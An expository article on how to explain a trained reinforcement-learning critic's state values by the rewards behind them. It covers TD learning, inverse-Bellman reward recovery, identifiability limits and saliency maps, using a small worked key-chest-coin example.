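# Explaining a trained critic's state values by the rewards they came from

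## What a critic learns and four ways to ask why it rates a state highly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards. The agent takes actions in an environment, which returns numbers that count as good or bad, such as a point in a game or a penalty for a collision. Many agents contain a critic, a learned function that estimates the discounted reward still to come from the agent's present situation. During training, this estimate helps to tell good actions from bad ones. People who inspect the trained agent may also want to know why the critic gives one situation 7.2 and another 2.7, and which rewards account for the difference. The question "why is this number high?" has at least four readings, and a correct answer to one can be a wrong answer to another.

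### States, rewards and values

Murphy (2024) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent keeps an internal state, uses a rule called the policy to choose an action based on that state, and then updates the state using the observation the environment sends back. A common simplification is to assume that the observation reveals everything relevant about the environment, so $s$ can stand for both the agent's state and the environment's. The policy may be random, in which case $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

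After each step the agent receives a reward $R$. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The state-value function $V$ gives the return to expect from a state under a given policy, and the action-value function $Q$ gives the return to expect if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows the policy:

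$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s] \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s, a]$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes values as a way of turning statistics of the future into properties of the present.

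Take a world with three states. In state K the agent holds a key. From there its policy goes with equal probability to A, a chest that the key opens and that pays 10, or to B, a coin that pays 6. The walk itself pays nothing, the episode ends after the payment, and the discount is 0.9. Then V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 6. Setting off for the chest from K has a Q of 0.9 × 10 = 9, setting off for the coin has a Q of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and so

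$$V(K) = 0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 5.4 = 7.2$$

The chest contributes 4.5 of the 7.2, and the coin contributes the other 2.7. These are the future-reward shares of V(K), the parts of the value that come from each later reward event. The critic stores only the total, but anyone who knows the layout, the rewards and the policy can compute the shares. They depend on the policy as well as the rewards. If the agent always walked to the chest, V(K) would be 9 and the coin would have no share.

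### How a reward travels backwards

An agent rarely has the layout in advance, so it has to estimate V from experience. One way, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the episode ends and then move the estimate toward the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning makes a correction after every single step:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)]$$

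The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed term is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one that combines the reward just received with the estimate for the next state. This update is an example of bootstrapping, which means updating a state's value from the next state's estimated value instead of the full return that followed.

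Suppose that all values start at 0 and that $\alpha$ is 0.5. Five episodes then go like this:

| Episode | Route | V(A) | V(B) | V(K) | Chest's part of V(K) | Coin's part of V(K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K to A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | K to B | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | K to A | 7.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 4 | K to B | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2.475 | 1.125 | 1.35 |
| 5 | K to A | 8.75 | 4.5 | 4.6125 | 3.9375 | 0.675 |

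In episode 1, the agent moves from K to A and receives no reward. V(A) is still 0, so V(K) does not change. The agent then opens the chest, and V(A) moves halfway to 10. This does not affect V(K) until episode 3, when the agent next walks to the chest. The update then discounts V(A) = 5 to 4.5 and moves V(K) halfway to that value. The chest reward would affect a state one step before K only on yet another visit, through a fraction of V(K) that already mixes the chest and coin rewards.

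The critic stores only the sum of the last two columns, not the separate parts. In episode 4 the chest's part falls from 2.25 to 1.125, although nothing about the chest has changed, because each update keeps half of the old mixture and adds half of a new one. The number 10 also never appears in any update of V(K), because the reward on the step out of K is always 0 and K gains value only through V(A) and V(B). With step sizes that shrink over time, the estimates settle at 10, 6 and 7.2. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.5, V(K) keeps fluctuating, since each walk to the chest pulls it toward 9 and each walk to the coin pulls it toward 5.4.

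A Monte Carlo critic would also end up with a single number, so bootstrapping is not the only cause of the loss of information. But bootstrapping does put a chain of other estimates between a reward and the values that depend on it. Most current agents also use a neural network instead of a table. The network computes every state's value from one shared set of weights, so an update at A also shifts the values of K and any other state whose input resembles A's. This makes even the outside observer's columns hard to keep.

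Neuroscientists have described the same loss in animals. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) contrasts two ways of valuing an action. Tree search works out the action's consequences step by step. Caching, which is also how a temporal-difference critic works, stores a single number for the action's long-run value. This number takes little computation to use but is "divorced from the outcomes themselves".

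### The actor need not obey the critic

In an actor-critic agent the critic does not choose the actions. A separate function, the actor, holds the policy, and the temporal-difference error grades each action after the agent has taken it. Once the values have settled, a walk from K to the chest gives an error of 0 + 9 − 7.2 = +1.8, and a walk to the coin gives 0 + 5.4 − 7.2 = −1.8. The training rule changes the actor's weights $\theta$ in proportion to the error $\delta$:

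$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha_\theta\,\delta\,\nabla \ln \pi(a|s,\theta)$$

This makes the chest more likely and the coin less. (The running example holds the actor at equal odds so that the numbers stay put.)

The critic therefore influences the agent's behaviour through training. The finished agent runs only the actor, so an engineer could delete the critic without changing what the agent does. V(K) alone could not pick an action anyway, because it doesn't compare the chest with the coin. That comparison requires Q, or V together with a model of where each action leads. Garcin and McInroe (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that when the actor and critic have separate internal representations, the actor's tends to specialise in information relevant to action, and the critic's in value and the dynamics of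 the environment. They also found that a separate critic plays an important role in exploration and data collection during training, so it influences the agent even when the representations differ. Still, an explanation of V(K) explains the critic's estimate and may not explain why the agent turned left.

Explaining a critic's value means starting from the value and looking for the rewards it came from, whereas the related problem of credit assignment starts from an outcome and distributes credit among the actions that came before. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate credit assignment with a small decision problem in which the first action alone determines the outcome. In such a problem, a later action on the good branch has a high value because the reward is coming, but it does not affect whether the reward arrives.

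### Four questions about one number

Freeze the critic, that is, stop changing its weights and study it as it stands. It returns 7.2 for K. Someone who wants to know why might be asking any of these:

1. Which present features move the estimate? (the feature question)
2. Which rewards would in fact follow? (the outcome question)
3. Which future does the estimate rest on? (the forecast question)
4. Which past rewards produced it? (the provenance question)

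The answer to the feature question is that the agent has the key. Suppose the network's input includes a flag for the key, and that in training the agent also passed through the same room without one, found the chest locked and could gain only the coin. The value there is 2.7, so switching off the flag lowers the estimate by 4.5. Feature attribution divides an estimate in this way among the parts of the present input or the units of a hidden layer. The drop equals the chest's share only because the key in this example has no use except opening the chest. A table has no features, since K is a single row and the only present fact that matters is being in K.

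We can answer the outcome question without the critic by running the policy from K many times in the world as it is now and recording the rewards. Half of the runs end in a reward of 10 and half in a reward of 6, each one step later. After discounting for that delay, the two rewards contribute 4.5 and 2.7 to the average return.

The forecast question is about the future assumed in the value of 7.2, which is 0.45 discounted visits to a chest worth 10 and 0.45 to a coin worth 6. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) address this question in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*. They criticize explanations of reinforcement learning agents for showing what in the present environment drives an action but not what the agent expects the action to achieve. An ordinary critic does not store these visit figures, and they prove that in general nobody can recover them from the values afterwards.

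An answer to the provenance question lists particular events in training. After the five episodes in the table, V(K) is 4.6125, of which 1.6875 comes from opening the chest in episode 1, 0.675 from the coin in episode 2, and 2.25 from opening the chest in episode 3. The rewards in episodes 4 and 5 came too late for any update to carry them to K, so they contribute nothing. The reward provenance of the estimate is this list of rewards, with the amount each contributed.

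### Where the answers come apart

The four answers are much the same in the undisturbed example, which is why people confuse them, but small changes to the example make the answers differ.

Suppose a lamp was lit in every training episode where the agent held the key, and dark in all the others. The network can then learn the right values from the lamp alone. If it does, darkening the lamp lowers the estimate by 4.5 and removing the key leaves it unchanged, even though the lamp gives no reward and opens nothing. The answer about features has changed, but the answers about outcomes, forecast and provenance have not.

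If someone empties the chest after training, the coin is the only reward that can follow K, and the true expected return from K drops to 2.7. The frozen critic still outputs 7.2, an estimate based on the full chest in training, and the key still changes that estimate by 4.5. A critic that keeps learning also lags behind. With a step size of 0.5, V(A) halves to 5 the first time the agent opens the empty chest, but V(K) doesn't change until the agent next walks from K to A.

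Psychologists run a version of this experiment on rats. They train hungry rats to press a lever for food, then make the food less appealing by overfeeding the rats or pairing the food with illness, and then test whether the rats still press. The rats get no food during the test, so they can't learn anything new about it. In the results that Daw and colleagues review, moderately trained rats press less, while rats with long training on one action and one outcome keep pressing, which is consistent with a cached value. Long training alone is not enough, because rats trained on two actions with two different rewards cut back even after a lot of training. It is a separate question whether a value that outlives its reward has changed from instrumental to intrinsic.

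The forecast and the outcome can also differ without any tampering. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed stock of past experience. The second agent's values reflected an overestimate of the chance of going bust after taking another card, and it stopped drawing too early. Simulating the game forward shows what the agent will do and what will happen to it, but not the overly pessimistic forecast behind its values. The causes they list for such gaps include randomness in the environment, differences between training and test conditions, systematic biases in the learning method and the reuse of stored experience.

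The rewards that a state's value predicts can differ from the rewards it was learned from. Suppose the agent learned the values of the chest and the coin in episodes that began at A or B, and a time limit cut off every episode from K when it reached A or B. Bootstrapping from V(A) and V(B) still brings V(K) to 7.2. That estimate predicts reward from a future visit to the chest or the coin, but the rewards that produced it all came from episodes that never visited K. The episodes that did visit K contain only zero rewards.

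The provenance question can mean different things, depending on which change we imagine. Deleting the update from the chest opening in episode 3 lowers the final V(K) from 4.6125 to 3.4875. Keeping the update but setting its reward to 0 lowers V(K) further, to 2.3625, because the critic then trains on an empty chest, which pulls its estimate down. Only the second change removes exactly the 2.25 that the reward contributed. *D'BEAST* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, builds on this difference. Its method replays a fixed training log exactly, so it can remove either a whole update or only the penalty inside it.

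Replaying a log with one reward removed assumes that the rest of the log would have been the same. But if the actor is learning too, one lucky opening early on might have turned it toward the chest, which it then opened a thousand times. Removing that early reward and replaying the rest would barely change V(K) from 9. If the agent is instead run again from the start without that reward, it may settle on the coin, with V(K) at 5.4. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the general point that two counterfactuals which coincide in static learning diverge once the learner shapes its own future data. Both figures are valid answers to different questions about the same reward, so anyone who explains a value by its reward history has to state which question they are answering.

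### Faithful and plausible explanations

People readily accept an explanation like "K is worth a lot because the key opens the chest." It is a false answer to the feature question for the critic that relies on the lamp, and a false answer to the outcome question once the chest is empty, but it sounds equally convincing in every case. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers must distinguish two properties of an explanation, which they name using terms from earlier work. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. A faithful explanation of a critic's value matches what the value in fact depends on.

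Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one a judge reads beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Human approval can't establish that an explanation is faithful, since people who could tell whether it fits the model would not need it. Better user performance can't establish this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and their results would improve, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its output.

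They also argue against a yes-or-no standard. An explanation simplifies, so it will fail somewhere, and the useful measure is how far and how often it fails. In the running example, an account of V(K) that mentions only the chest covers 4.5 of the 7.2, or 62.5 percent.

Two critics can give every state the same value but have learned from different rewards. One may have learned from a chest that always gives 10, the other from a chest that gives 20 half the times it is opened and nothing the rest. A method that traces values back to rewards should explain these two critics differently. Jacovi and Goldberg describe, without endorsing it, an assumption behind existing tests of faithfulness: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This implies that a method is unfaithful if it explains two identically behaving models differently, so the assumption does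 not carry over to provenance.

Faithfulness remains hard to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem because nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, whose results can vary with the task and the model. With a critic in a small test world, an experimenter can instead place a known reward in the environment, called a planted reward source, and compute its true share of each value before testing any explanation method.

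### Which methods address which question

Saliency maps address the feature question by colouring each part of an input according to its effect on the output. Changing one part of the input and measuring the new value addresses it more directly. Network attribution applies the feature question to a hidden layer by dividing the value among the layer's units. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a total among its contributors. They address the feature question when the contributors are parts of the state, and questions about the future when the contributors are rewards.

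Forward simulation addresses the outcome question by running the agent onward from the state. Three kinds of method address the forecast question. Belief maps are tables of discounted future visits that the agent learns alongside its values. Successor features are the expected discounted sum of future state features under a policy. Other methods split a value by the time or source of later rewards, which gives the forecast in units of reward. Probes, small models that read a chosen quantity from a network's hidden activations, address a weaker form of the forecast question, which is whether the activations contain any information about the coming outcome.

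Training-data attribution, which estimates how a model's output would change if given training experiences had been absent or different, is the only family of methods that addresses the provenance question. *RL-IF* (2026) extends it to online learning by tracking how a change to one sample affects later updates and data collection. But much of this work explains something other than a critic's output. *BXRL* (2026), for example, describes a 2025 framework that finds the training experiences that most influenced an agent's tendency to take a given action or most improved its overall performance. Applying the same technique to V(K) requires making the critic's output the target and choosing which counterfactual to use, the deleted update or the emptied chest.

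## Whether a value function can reveal its reward sources

In general, the rewards or future events behind a trained critic's values can't be recovered from the values alone. Yau and colleagues argue this, and also that the information has to be collected while the agent trains. But an explainer who also knows how the agent moves through its environment can do much better, and in the running example can recover the chest and coin rewards exactly.

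### The impossibility argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation of the relevant kind names the future states that a value estimate takes into account, with the probability of each.
2. A post-hoc explainer, meaning one who arrives after training, has only the value estimates to work from.
3. In some environments two different futures give exactly the same value.
4. A method that uses only values must return the same explanation for both futures, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

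Yau and colleagues support the third step with a small example that has no discounting or randomness. From the start, $s_0$, the agent moves up to $s_1$ or down to $s_2$, and neither move gives a reward. At $s_1$, moving up again gives a reward of 2 and moving down gives 1. At $s_2$, moving down again gives 2 and moving up gives 1. Going up twice and going down twice are both optimal, and both give $V(s_0) = 2$, so we can't tell from this value which route the agent will take. The action values don't help either, because both moves from $s_0$ have a Q-value of 2.

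Ties like this also occur in trained agents. In Taxi, a standard test game in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination, Yau and colleagues found a position where the best and second-best actions belonged to two different, equally good plans. They add that, because of this ambiguity, a second model can't be trained to predict an agent's future from how earlier agents with similar Q-values behaved.

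### What the argument assumes

Yau and colleagues state their theorem for every environment with more than one optimal policy, but their proof gives only one such environment. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, read it as a single counterexample, which shows only that post-hoc explanation is not always possible. That reading seems right. If two buttons in a room open the same door, for example, the agent has two optimal policies, one for each button, but it can expect only one sequence of rooms.

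Even in the chain, an explainer can recover more about the reward sources than it first appears. The last moves end the episode, so their Q-values equal their rewards, and anyone with the full Q-table and a map of the chain can read off all four. They can also tell that an agent at $s_1$ will go up, because that move has a Q-value of 2 and the alternative has 1. Only the first move is uncertain, and the explainer can look at the policy to resolve it. If the actor goes up from $s_0$ nine times in ten, the upper reward contributes 1.8 of the value of 2 and the lower reward contributes 0.2.

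The theorem therefore depends on its second premise, that the explainer has only the state values. This is a strong restriction for an engineer who has the whole agent on disk, but a realistic one for an outsider who receives only a critic.

### Why not simulate the agent?

The same reviewer asked what Yau and colleagues' method offers over running the agent forward and recording the states it visits, which the reviewer called "a pretty easy thing to do". Yau and colleagues answered that the future a value is based on can differ from the future that would occur, as it did for the pessimistic blackjack agent. The reviewer liked this idea but thought the example showed only that someone can engineer such a case, and wanted evidence from realistic settings. Another reviewer also asked for a comparison with simulation, and the meta-reviewer asked for experiments showing that the mismatch occurs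 in the real world.

One of the paper's experiments shows a less contrived mismatch. In Cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The physics is deterministic, so two simulations from the same starting point are identical. But the agent sees position, speed and angle only in coarse bins, so many slightly different situations, with different futures, share one entry in its value table. The value in that entry averages over all of those futures, while a simulation shows only one.

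Simulation also answers the forecast question if the critic is accurate, the test environment matches the training environment, and the simulated starting points match the situations the critic treats as the same. The reviewer suggested that people without a simulator could build a model of the environment from recorded data, but any error in that model would carry over into the explanation.

### Recovering rewards from exact values

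An explainer who knows the dynamics (where each action leads, and with what probability) and the policy can combine them into a table $P$. Each entry of $P$ is the probability that the agent moves from one state to another in one step. Let $V$ be the list of exact values and $r$ the list of expected rewards for one step from each state. The Bellman equation states that a state's value is its expected one-step reward plus the discounted average value of the states that follow:

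$$V = r + \gamma P V$$

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual use of this equation, which is to solve for the values when the dynamics and rewards are known. The explainer has the values and wants the rewards, so the equation needs only rearranging:

$$r = V - \gamma P V$$

Everything on the right is known, so there is exactly one answer. In the running example,

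$$r(K) = 7.2 - 0.9\,(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6) = 0$$

and the episode ends after A and B, so r(A) = 10 and r(B) = 6. These are the true rewards of the walk, the chest and the coin.

The same knowledge also divides V(K) among the rewards. Solving the Bellman equation for $V$ gives

$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r, \qquad (I - \gamma P)^{-1} = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum on the right counts discounted future visits. For K it gives 1 visit to K itself, 0.45 to A and 0.45 to B. Multiplying by the rewards yields 4.5 for the chest and 2.7 for the coin, the two future-reward shares. The inverse exists whenever the discount is below 1, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) uses this fact to prove that, for a fixed policy, every reward function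 has exactly one Q-function and every Q-function exactly one reward function.

None of this contradicts Yau and colleagues, whose explainer doesn't have $P$. In practice, researchers invert the Bellman equation where the dynamics are easy to obtain. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) applies this inversion to language models, treating the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so the reward is the action's Q-value minus the value of the longer text. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the exact calculation in grid worlds, assuming the dynamics are fully known.

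### Two worlds with one table

Without $P$, the answer is no longer unique, even when no actions tie. The table V(K) = 7.2, V(A) = 10 and V(B) = 6 fits the familiar world, where the agent goes to the chest or the coin with equal probability and the walk gives no reward. It also fits a world where K always leads to the chest and the walk gives a reward of −1.8, since −1.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 7.2. The coin contributes 2.7 to V(K) in the first world but nothing in the second, where the chest contributes 9 and the walk contributes −1.8.

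There are infinitely many worlds in between. If K leads to the chest with probability $p$ and to the coin otherwise, the table fits as long as the step out of K pays

$$r(K) = 7.2 - 0.9\,[10p + 6(1-p)] = 1.8 - 3.6p$$

At $p = 0$, all of V(K) comes from the coin and a bonus of 1.8 for walking. The coin's share of V(K) can therefore be anything from 0 to 5.4, and reading the table more carefully will not narrow that range.

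These worlds also bear on the reviewers' question, because they show that a value can be accurate even if it wasn't learned from the rewards that appear in a simulation. Suppose an agent learned its values in the world where K always leads to the chest, and an engineer then moved the agent to the familiar world. V(K) would still be exactly right, but a simulation from K would show the agent reaching the coin half the time, even though the coin contributed nothing to the estimate.

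Values for a second policy can help. If the agent in the familiar world always went for the coin, V(K) would be 5.4, while in the world where every action leads to the chest it would stay at 7.2, so a value table for this policy would tell the two worlds apart. However, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that adding policies doesn't generally remove the ambiguity. The paper studies models of an environment, each consisting of rewards and dynamics, that produce the correct values for a given set of policies. Even if the set contains every possible policy, several models usually remain. For example, if part of the state, such as the background of an image, has no effect on any value, a model can let it change in any way. All of the remaining models lead a planner to an optimal policy, so the ambiguity doesn't harm planning, but it is a problem for someone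 who wants to know which future a value represents.

Critics for several goals can help when the rewards are known but the dynamics are not. Suppose K might also lead to an empty room worth 0, and the explainer knows that walking has a reward of 0. There is then one equation, 0.9 × (10p + 6q) = 7.2, for two unknowns, the probability $p$ of reaching the chest and $q$ of reaching the coin. Equal odds of the chest and the coin fit, but so does an 80 percent chance of the chest and a 20 percent chance of the empty room. A second critic, trained under the same policy but rewarded only for the coin, would have a value of 2.7 at K in the first case and 0 in the second. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives the general conditions. In a stochastic environment, the transition probabilities are unique if the values across goals form a matrix of full rank, meaning that no state's values are a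 weighted sum of the other states' values. For almost all choices of reward, this holds once there are at least as many goals as states.

### Errors in the critic

The inversion also requires exact values, and real critics are only approximately right. Suppose the critic puts V(A) at 11 instead of 10 and everything else is correct. Then

$$r(K) = 7.2 - 0.9\,(0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times 6) = -0.45$$

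The calculation has produced a penalty for leaving K that does not exist in the environment, and it has also raised the chest's reward to 11. Unfinished training causes the same kind of error. After the five episodes in the earlier table, the values are 4.6125 for K, 8.75 for A and 4.5 for B, and the inversion gives a reward of −1.35 at K, where the agent has only ever received 0. The inversion recovers the reward function that would make the critic's values correct, which need not match the rewards the environment actually gave.

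The problem gets worse when the agent looks far ahead. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 on every step has a value of 100 in every state. If the critic is off by 1 percent in a single state and right about the states that follow, the inverted reward there is 0 or 2 instead of 1. Errors that neighbouring states share distort the rewards much less. A critic that overestimates every state by 1 shifts the inverted rewards by only 0.01. A low average error in the values is therefore a poor predictor of accurate rewards, which depend mostly on the differences in value between successive states.

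Methods that invert learned critics include precautions against this. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), for example, computes reward targets from a learned Q and V, then clips them to a fixed range and normalises them to keep training stable. Clipping limits extreme values, but an invented penalty of 0.45 could easily fall within the allowed range.

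### Rewards that add up or cancel

Even with exact values and known dynamics, inverting the value function recovers only the expected reward for each state. If the chest contains gold worth 7 and a gem worth 3, the inversion returns 10. It would also return 10 for gold worth 15 and a trap worth −5. To find how much of V(K) is due to the gem, an explainer needs a reward map that lists each source separately.

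Rewards can also cancel out. Suppose that walking to the chest gives a reward of 1 and walking to the coin gives a reward of -1. The agent does each half the time, so V(K) is still 7.2 and the inversion gives an average reward of 0 at K. A critic that estimates Q would reveal the difference, because the two actions would be worth 10 and 4.4 instead of 9 and 5.4.

Q also cannot reveal the source of a reward when chance, rather than the agent, selects the outcome. Suppose K has a single door, which opens on the chest or the coin with equal probability. Adding 2 to the reward when it opens on the chest and subtracting 2 when it opens on the coin leaves every Q-value and V-value unchanged. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that when the dynamics, the policy and the exact Q-function are known,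 the rewards are determined except for changes like this one, which keep the expected reward of each action in each state the same. They call such a change S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. If rewards can depend only on the state and the action, no such change is possible, and the rewards are fully determined.

The original and altered rewards give the same values in the original environment, but they can give different values when the environment changes. If someone wedges the door so that it always opens on the chest, K is worth 9 under the original rewards and 11 under the altered ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large. For any action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and any chosen number, some reward function fits the old Q-values perfectly and makes the action's expected reward in the new environment equal to that number. A reward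 account recovered from values may therefore fail as soon as the environment changes, which is often when people want an explanation.

### What behaviour leaves open and values settle

Much of the theory on this subject comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the harder problem of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour without access to a critic. Several reward functions usually fit the same policy, so researchers call the reward partially identifiable.

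The best-known source of this ambiguity is potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, looked for extra rewards that a designer can add to speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal. Their answer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state and pays the agent for the discounted change in potential on each step:

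$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They also showed that, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, no other change is safe unless the designer knows more about the environment. In the running example, let the chest state A have a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. Entering A now gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the reward for opening the chest falls by 5, to 5. The value of setting off for the chest from K is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, so the best action does not change. But part of the chest's reward has moved to the walk, and a correct breakdown of V(K) is now 2.25 from walking to the chest, 2.25 from opening it and 2.7 from the coin.

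Someone who watches only the agent's behaviour cannot detect this change, but the value table reveals it, because V(A) has fallen from 10 to 5. In general, shaping lowers each state's value by exactly its potential. Skalse and colleagues use this to compare what different kinds of evidence leave open:

- Exact Q-values leave open only rewards that cancel across chance outcomes.
- A policy that chooses better actions more often, in a fixed mathematical relation to their values, also leaves potential shaping open. In one common version of this relation, with the two actions at K worth 9 and 5.4, the odds are about 37 to 1 in favour of the chest. These odds reveal the gap of 3.6 but not the values themselves.
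- A strictly optimal policy leaves even more open. An agent that always walks to the chest shows only that the chest is worth more than the coin, so a reward of 7 would explain its behaviour as well as a reward of 7,000.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, state the relation between behaviour and values most directly. They study agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, and they assume that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount and the size of the bonus. For any value function, exactly one reward function produces both that value function and the observed policy. The policy alone does not determine the rewards, because $n$ states and $k$ actions give $nk$ rewards to find, and the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers (the probabilities in each state must add up to 1). The $n$ missing numbers are the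 values of the $n$ states, which are what a critic estimates.

Without a critic, researchers have to get the missing numbers elsewhere. Cao and colleagues show that observing agents with the same rewards but different discounts, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. Economists often assume they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "far from innocuous". Newer methods face the same limit. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) ranks the actions within each state exactly but cannot compare one state with another. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit to continuous states and actions, where potential shaping and rewards in situations the agent never reaches remain undetermined.

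Inferring rewards from behaviour also requires a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that for people such a model will always be partly wrong. Inferring rewards from a critic instead requires assuming that its values are correct for the policy in question. An engineer with a simulator can at least test this assumption by comparing the values with the returns the policy gets in simulation.

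### Many histories, one table

The inversion recovers the expected reward in each state, but not which rewards a value came from. For instance, a chest that always gives a reward of 10 and one that gives 20 half the time and nothing otherwise can produce identical value tables.

Part of a state's value may not come from rewards. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners. One received potential-based shaping rewards. The other received none, but started with each state's potential added to its Q-values. Given the same experiences, both learners' Q-values change by the same amount at every step, and under almost all commonly used policies the learners behave identically. An explainer therefore can't tell from behaviour whether an agent received shaping rewards. The final Q-values aren't enough either unless the explainer knows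 the starting ones, because a high value may be left over from initialization.

More training gradually erases the history behind a critic's values. Grimm and colleagues note that repeated Bellman updates for a policy lead to the same values from any starting table. Exact values make the reward function recoverable, but the closer a critic comes to them, the less its table depends on where it started or in what order the rewards arrived.

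### Which extra information restores which answer

Yau and colleagues address this problem by learning a belief map during training. Other additions restore other parts of the explanation. The table below applies when the explainer already has the frozen critic's values for every state.

| Added information | What it restores | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | The agent's choice where actions tie | Where the actions lead, and so both the rewards and the future visits |
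| Dynamics alone | The states each action can lead to | Which actions the agent takes, and the rewards |
| Policy and training dynamics | With an exact critic, the expected reward in each state and each state's share of the value | Separate sources in one state, rewards that cancel, and provenance |
| Reward map alone | Which sources pay, where and how much | How many visits to each source the value rests on |
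| Policy, present dynamics and present reward map | The true future-reward share of every source, and the critic's error in each state | The forecast behind a wrong value, and provenance |
| Reward maps and exact critics for many varied goals, with the policy | The dynamics | Provenance |
| Complete training log, with starting values and update rule | Provenance and, for a tabular critic, the forecast, both by replaying the log | What the agent would have gone on to do if a reward had been different |

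## Saliency maps and edited inputs

Someone who has only a frozen critic can change its input and see how the value changes, even though they can't read off the rewards it forecasts or the rewards it was trained on. These edits help show which features of the input affect the value. They can be as small as changing the brightness of one pixel or as large as removing the agent's key. Researchers have sometimes used such results to name the reward behind a value, but that requires information the edits don't provide.

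### Slopes and blurs

Gradient saliency measures how steeply the value changes with each input number $x_i$, such as the brightness of a pixel:

$$S_i(x) = \frac{\partial V(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network gives all of these slopes, so the method is cheap. But a slope describes only tiny changes. Suppose the critic in the running example computes $V = 2.7 + 4.5\min(1, 2k)$, where $k$ is the key flag. Switching the flag from 1 to 0 still lowers the value by 4.5, yet the slope at $k = 1$ is zero because the output has already levelled off. The map would leave the key dark. (Integrated gradients, which average the slopes along a path from a baseline input to the real one, recover the 4.5.)

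Perturbation saliency makes a larger change. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the screen and run the network again. Let $A(I)$ be a blurred copy of the image $I$, and let $M_{ij}$ be a mask that is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades out around it. The altered image and the critic's saliency at that pixel are

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I) \odot M_{ij}, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[V(I) - V(I')]^2$$

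where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The blur makes an object's position uncertain without adding new edges or colours, as a grey square would.

Squaring the difference removes its sign and exaggerates large effects relative to small ones. If blurring the chest lowers a value by 4.5 and blurring the coin lowers it by 2.7, the map shows half the squared difference for each, 10.1 and 3.6. If blurring an enemy raises the value by 4.5, the map also shows 10.1 for the enemy.

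### What the Atari maps suggested

Greydanus and colleagues trained actor-critic agents on Atari video games, a standard set of tests, and drew separate saliency maps for the actor and the critic. The two maps usually highlighted very different regions. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the critic's map was almost blank until the agent began to tunnel through the wall, then stayed bright on the far left of the wall for about 70 frames. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien, the critic's map then highlighted the same alien, and the agent shot it. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that the critic highlights the target "in anticipation of an upcoming reward".

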